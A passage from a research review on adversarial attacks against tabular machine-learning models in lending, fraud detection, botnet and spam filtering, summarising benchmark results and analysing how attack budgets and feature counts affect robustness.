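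max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

CAA then proceeds in stages:

1. It computes the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties, so that each step both misleads the model and moves towards a valid record. It sets the gradient to zero for columns that the attacker can't change.
2. After each step, it repairs the record. It rounds whole-number columns and overwrites any column that a rule fixes exactly, such as the instalment.
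3. If that fails, it repeats the process with momentum and a step size that adapts to progress.
4. If that also fails, it runs an evolutionary search called MOEVA. The search keeps a population of altered records and breeds new ones from those that best combine fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradient.

The stages contribute very unequally. On Lending Club data, the TabTransformer network correctly classified 70.6% of the bad loans before any attack. The first gradient attack alone reduced this to 58.4%, the adaptive version to 47.7% and the search to 15.0%. All the stages together reduced it to 13.5%. The gradient stages mainly save time, because the slow search runs only on the records where they failed. For another network, CAA took about a tenth as long as the search alone.

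The gradient attacks fooled none of the neural networks on records of network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), but the search reduced one network's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust on tabular data.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compares two black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack, with and without constraints that make them obey the data's rules. Black-box attacks don't use the model's gradients. The constraints added little to the running time. HopSkipJump found about four times as many adversarial examples as BoundaryAttack, but they lay farther from the original records.

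### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used a later version of CAA for TabularBench, the first broad benchmark of this kind. It covers five datasets and five types of neural network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the median over the five networks:

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
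|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 28 | 67.4% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| Phishing web addresses | 63 | 93.4% | 11.0% | 69.8% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 77.5% | 50.3% | 58.4% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 95.3% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

Robust accuracy varied widely around the medians, even between networks with similar ordinary accuracy. With ordinary training on the loan data, it ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Adversarial training raised it to 70.3% for TabTransformer and 63.0% for RLN, but left the other three networks below 13%. Two of those three had largely stopped recognising bad loans even without an attack.

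All these accuracies cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, so a model that flags everything would score 100%. One network, trained adversarially with added synthetic records, flagged every loan, and its accuracy on good and bad loans together was 20%. Synthetic records also raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 70.3% to 78.5%, but some of this apparent gain came from rejecting more good borrowers, since its accuracy on all loans fell from 59% to 53%.

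The benchmark also shows that an attack that ignores the rules can make a vulnerable model look robust. Such an attack had no effect on the ordinary TabTransformer for loans, because the evaluation counts an invalid record as a failed attempt. The attack that obeyed the rules reduced the model's accuracy from 69.5% to 7.9%.

### Fraud detection and lending

Zeng and colleagues examined this problem in four public financial datasets, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per numerical column. They measured performance by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the good ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad cases. For a small neural network, the results were:

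| Dataset | Features after encoding | PR-AUC without attack | Attack without rules | Attack with rules and fixed columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 30 | 0.683 | 0.598 | not tested |
| Simulated card fraud | 75 | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Lending Club loans | 188 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 537 | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |

The unrestricted attack changed the predictions for many loan records, but on average only 3.7 of those records were valid. A lender that discarded invalid records might conclude that its model was safe. When Zeng and colleagues recalculated the instalment after every step, the number of valid successes rose to 2,071. Restricting the attack to columns that an applicant can influence raised the number further, to 2,832 out of roughly 26,800 test loans, because the attack no longer broke rules involving the other columns.

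In the online payments data, most of the damage came through columns that a payer can't influence. Repairing the categories alone left the PR-AUC at 0.079, but freezing those columns brought it back to 0.412. In the simulated card data, most of the damage came from impossible categories, and repairing them was enough to raise the PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440. A budget of 0.1 can't switch a category, because it changes a 1 to 0.9 and a 0 to 0.1 at most, and the repair restores the original values.

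The card-fraud result is too uncertain to compare with the others. Only 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, so the test set contains about ten frauds, and the PR-AUC varied widely between runs.

Decision trees are common in finance and have no useful gradients, but they can still be attacked. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost, a widely used tree model, with a method that doesn't need gradients. When no rules restricted the attack, the model's PR-AUC on the online payments fell to 0.037. For the neural network, adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with rules. It raised the PR-AUC under the restricted attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, and by less than 0.08 on the other two. Clipping extreme values before prediction did not reliably help.

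#### Four columns out of 28

Niewzwaag and colleagues let the attacker change six of the 28 features in their Lending Club data: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, the share of that credit in use, loan purpose and postal code. The gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) could change only the first four, which are numerical. FGSM and PGD could change each value by at most a tenth of its column's range. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, had no fixed limit. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and can also swap categories.

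The researchers trained three kinds of model and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan as safer than a randomly chosen bad one. They also measured the share of bad loans that each model caught:

| Model | AUC, no attack | AUC, FGSM | AUC, DeepFool | AUC, noise | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught, FGSM | Bad loans caught, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
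| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 76% | 65% | 56% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 76% | 66% | 51% |

PGD did no better than FGSM against logistic regression, as expected for a linear model. AUC fell moderately, and random extreme values caused about as much damage as carefully chosen changes. But AUC understates the attackers' gains, since DeepFool cut the share of bad loans that the transformer caught from about three in four to one in two.

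The AUC of about 0.90 is surprisingly high, because TabularBench's models reached only 0.71 to 0.72 on loans from the same lender. One possible reason is the postal code, which Niewzwaag and colleagues kept, while TabularBench removed address details. If the postal code carries much of the predictive signal, the gradient attacks could not change much of what the model relied on.

These attacks changed only columns that an applicant might influence, but they did not keep related columns consistent. For example, they could raise an applicant's income without adjusting the debt ratio. Zeng and colleagues would also allow fewer of the changes, since they treat credit-bureau records as fixed.

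After training on FGSM-altered loans, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.947 on such loans, compared with 0.898 on unaltered ones. The transformer reached 0.980. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that adversarial training appeared to work so well because the attack shifts bad loans by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise the shift.

That can't happen when the attacker targets the trained model itself. With a linear score, FGSM always pushes a bad loan towards approval, so the AUC can only fall. The altered test loans must therefore have been aimed at some other model, probably the ordinary one. The high figures show that a lender can learn to spot a known manipulation, but they don't measure how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to the model. Training on gradient attacks also did little against the random noise.

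#### A smaller study and the wider literature

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, changing each column by at most 0.05 standard deviations. PGD reduced the network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the predicted loss on the loan portfolio by about 5%. The attack kept each column within a plausible range but did not enforce rules between columns. Baviskar does not name the dataset or give its number of columns, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

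All these finance studies used stored data, and none attacked a live lending or payment system. CAA and the restricted version of the FraudBench attack come closest to what a real applicant could do, but neither measures what a false statement would cost the applicant or how likely the lender is to detect it. A review of 53 studies, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found that researchers consistently prioritised whether an attack works but covered its feasibility and plausibility unevenly.

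### Whether generous budgets explain the weakness

In the model of many weak features, a classifier with 28 features and 99% accuracy falls to chance when every feature moves by 0.44 standard deviations. The required shift is only 0.04 standard deviations for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, and 0.006 for a 224×224 photograph. So if tabular models fail under small changes, the reason should be something other than a large number of features.

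One candidate is the size of the budgets, which vary a good deal when expressed in standard deviations:

| Attack | Stated budget | Approximate change per feature, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 8/255 of the brightness range | 0.13, if a pixel's standard deviation is a quarter of the range |
| Baviskar | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.05 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 |
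| Niewzwaag and colleagues | a tenth of the range | 0.4 for the share of credit in use, if it runs from 0 to 100% |
| TabularBench, loans | ℓ2 length of 0.5 | 0.5, if all 28 columns move equally and a standard deviation is a fifth of the range |

The last two budgets are several times as large as the one for images, and close to the 0.44 that the model requires. The TabularBench figure assumes that its columns run from 0 to 1, in which case an attacker could also use the whole budget to move one column by half its range. The Lending Club figure would be larger if the researchers left more outliers in the data.

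Generous budgets can't explain the other two results, because those budgets are smaller than the one for images. Low accuracy probably matters more there. A model that is right only slightly more often than chance has most of its inputs near the decision boundary, so a small push changes many answers. In the weak-features model, the AUC under attack is

AUC = Φ(√(2d) · (μ − ε)/σ)

where μ is the strength of each feature and σ its noise. Ten features are enough to reproduce Baviskar's fall from 0.735 to 0.658 at an ε of 0.05. With the same ten features, the formula gives 0.72 at an ε of 0.01 and 0.57 at 0.1, close to Baviskar's values of about 0.71 and 0.56. For a loan model with an AUC of 0.72, like those in TabularBench, moving 17 equally weak columns by 0.1 standard deviations would reduce the ranking to chance. A model with 17 columns and 99% accuracy would need a change of 0.57.

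TabularBench's loan models have both weaknesses. When the weak-features model has an accuracy of 67%, an attack needs to change each of 28 columns by only 0.085 standard deviations, less than a fifth of what the budget appears to allow.

The number of columns that the attacker controls also matters. Niewzwaag and colleagues' logistic regression caught 75.8% of bad loans. If its 28 features were equally strong and an attacker could move four of them by 0.41 standard deviations, it would catch 65%, the same as the measured figure under FGSM. The close agreement is partly luck, because real columns differ in strength and the exact budget is uncertain. But the calculation shows that changing a few columns can lower the detection rate this much even when the model doesn't have a large number of features.

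### Comparing datasets with different numbers of features

In TabularBench, robust accuracy after ordinary training rises with the number of features. The median is 2.4% at 28 features, 50.3% at 186, and about 94% at both 756 and 24,222. Taken at face value, this contradicts the usual claim that models with more input features are more vulnerable.

However, the comparison doesn't fairly test that claim, which concerns changes of equal size per feature. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for every dataset. Spread evenly, it allows a change of 0.094 per feature for the loans but only 0.003 for the malware. In the weak-features model, the ℓ2 length needed to change a prediction doesn't depend on d, so models with the same ordinary accuracy should be about equally vulnerable under a fixed ℓ2 budget.

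Several other differences could produce the rise:

- **Ordinary accuracy** is lowest for the loans, which leaves their models with the narrowest margins.
- **The attacker's control** varies. Only 432 of the 756 botnet features are mutable, and the attacker can't reduce the number of connections.
- **The rules** are harder to satisfy in some datasets. The botnet data has 360 of them, and each of the seven malware rules involves most of the features.
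- **The attack** may be too weak for large tables. It used ten gradient steps and 100 generations of search for every dataset, though a search through 24,222 features is much harder than one through 28.

FraudBench is a better test because it uses the same budget per numerical column for every dataset. Without rules, the neural network's PR-AUC fell by 12% with 30 features, 99% with 75, 66% with 188 and 83% with 537. With rules and fixed columns, the drops for the last three datasets were 20%, 66% and 5%, so the dataset with the most features was the least affected. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and one has only about ten frauds in its test set, but there is no sign that the number of features has a strong effect.

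The features of a table are hard to count because encoding changes their number. TabularBench's summary lists 28 features for the Lending Club data, but its networks receive 47 inputs after encoding. Zeng and colleagues start with 63 columns from the same lender and end up with 188. One-hot encoding raises d without adding information, much as copying pixels does. It also creates directions in which valid records never vary, and attackers can exploit these only if the lender accepts impossible categories.

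### Adding and removing columns

A cleaner experiment would vary the number of columns in one table while keeping the task and budget fixed. None of the finance studies did this. The closest evidence comes from spam filtering, where removing features can make a filter easier to evade.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes several earlier findings of this kind. It explains them using spam filters that record whether each word in a dictionary appears in an email. A filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer has to add or disguise fewer words to get past it.

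The weak-features model gives the same result, and shows that it depends on how one measures the attack. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 and the filter simply adds them up. For an accuracy of 99%, the average total must be about 2.33·√d, and flipping one feature changes the total by 2. An attacker who must flip features outright then needs about 1.2·√d flips:

| Features kept, with accuracy held at 99% | Flips needed | Share of features flipped | Change needed if every feature can move slightly |
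|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.23 standard deviations |
| 400 | 23 | 6% | 0.12 standard deviations |

Removing 300 features halves the number of flips an attacker needs, but doubles the change needed in each feature if the attacker can alter all of them. Feature selection therefore weakens the model against attackers who flip individual features, and strengthens it against those who alter every feature, such as someone who changes every pixel of an image. Spammers who edit words and applicants who must falsify separate facts are closer to the attackers who flip individual features.

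Which features remain also matters. Zhang and colleagues built a selection method that adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever gives the best combination of ordinary accuracy and security. They measured security as the average number of words a spammer would have to change. They first cut a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy, then compared their method with ordinary selection for filters of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. They trained each filter on 2,500 emails.

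Without an attack, the two methods caught similar amounts of spam when the filters were set to block 1% of legitimate email. When spammers could change up to 20 words, the security-aware filters caught significantly more, even if the spammer had to plan the attack on a substitute filter trained on 500 emails. Each comparison used the same number of words, so d can't explain the difference. Spammers have to change more words to get past a filter that relies evenly on many of them.

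*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) instead proposes feature selection as a defence. It compares models with different numbers of features by the normalised average of the smallest distortions that fool them. The table shows why the choice of normalisation matters.

For a lender, whether a new column makes the model easier or harder to fool depends on who controls that column. Extra columns that the applicant can't alter reduce the influence of those the applicant can, by the rule for partly changeable inputs. Suppose an applicant controls four of 28 equally strong columns and the model catches 76% of bad loans. To reduce the model to chance, the applicant would have to change each of the four by 0.93 standard deviations. With 100 columns in total and the same accuracy, each would have to change by 1.75 standard deviations. If the extra columns are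 self-reported, the applicant can change them too, and the change needed in each column gets smaller as columns are added.
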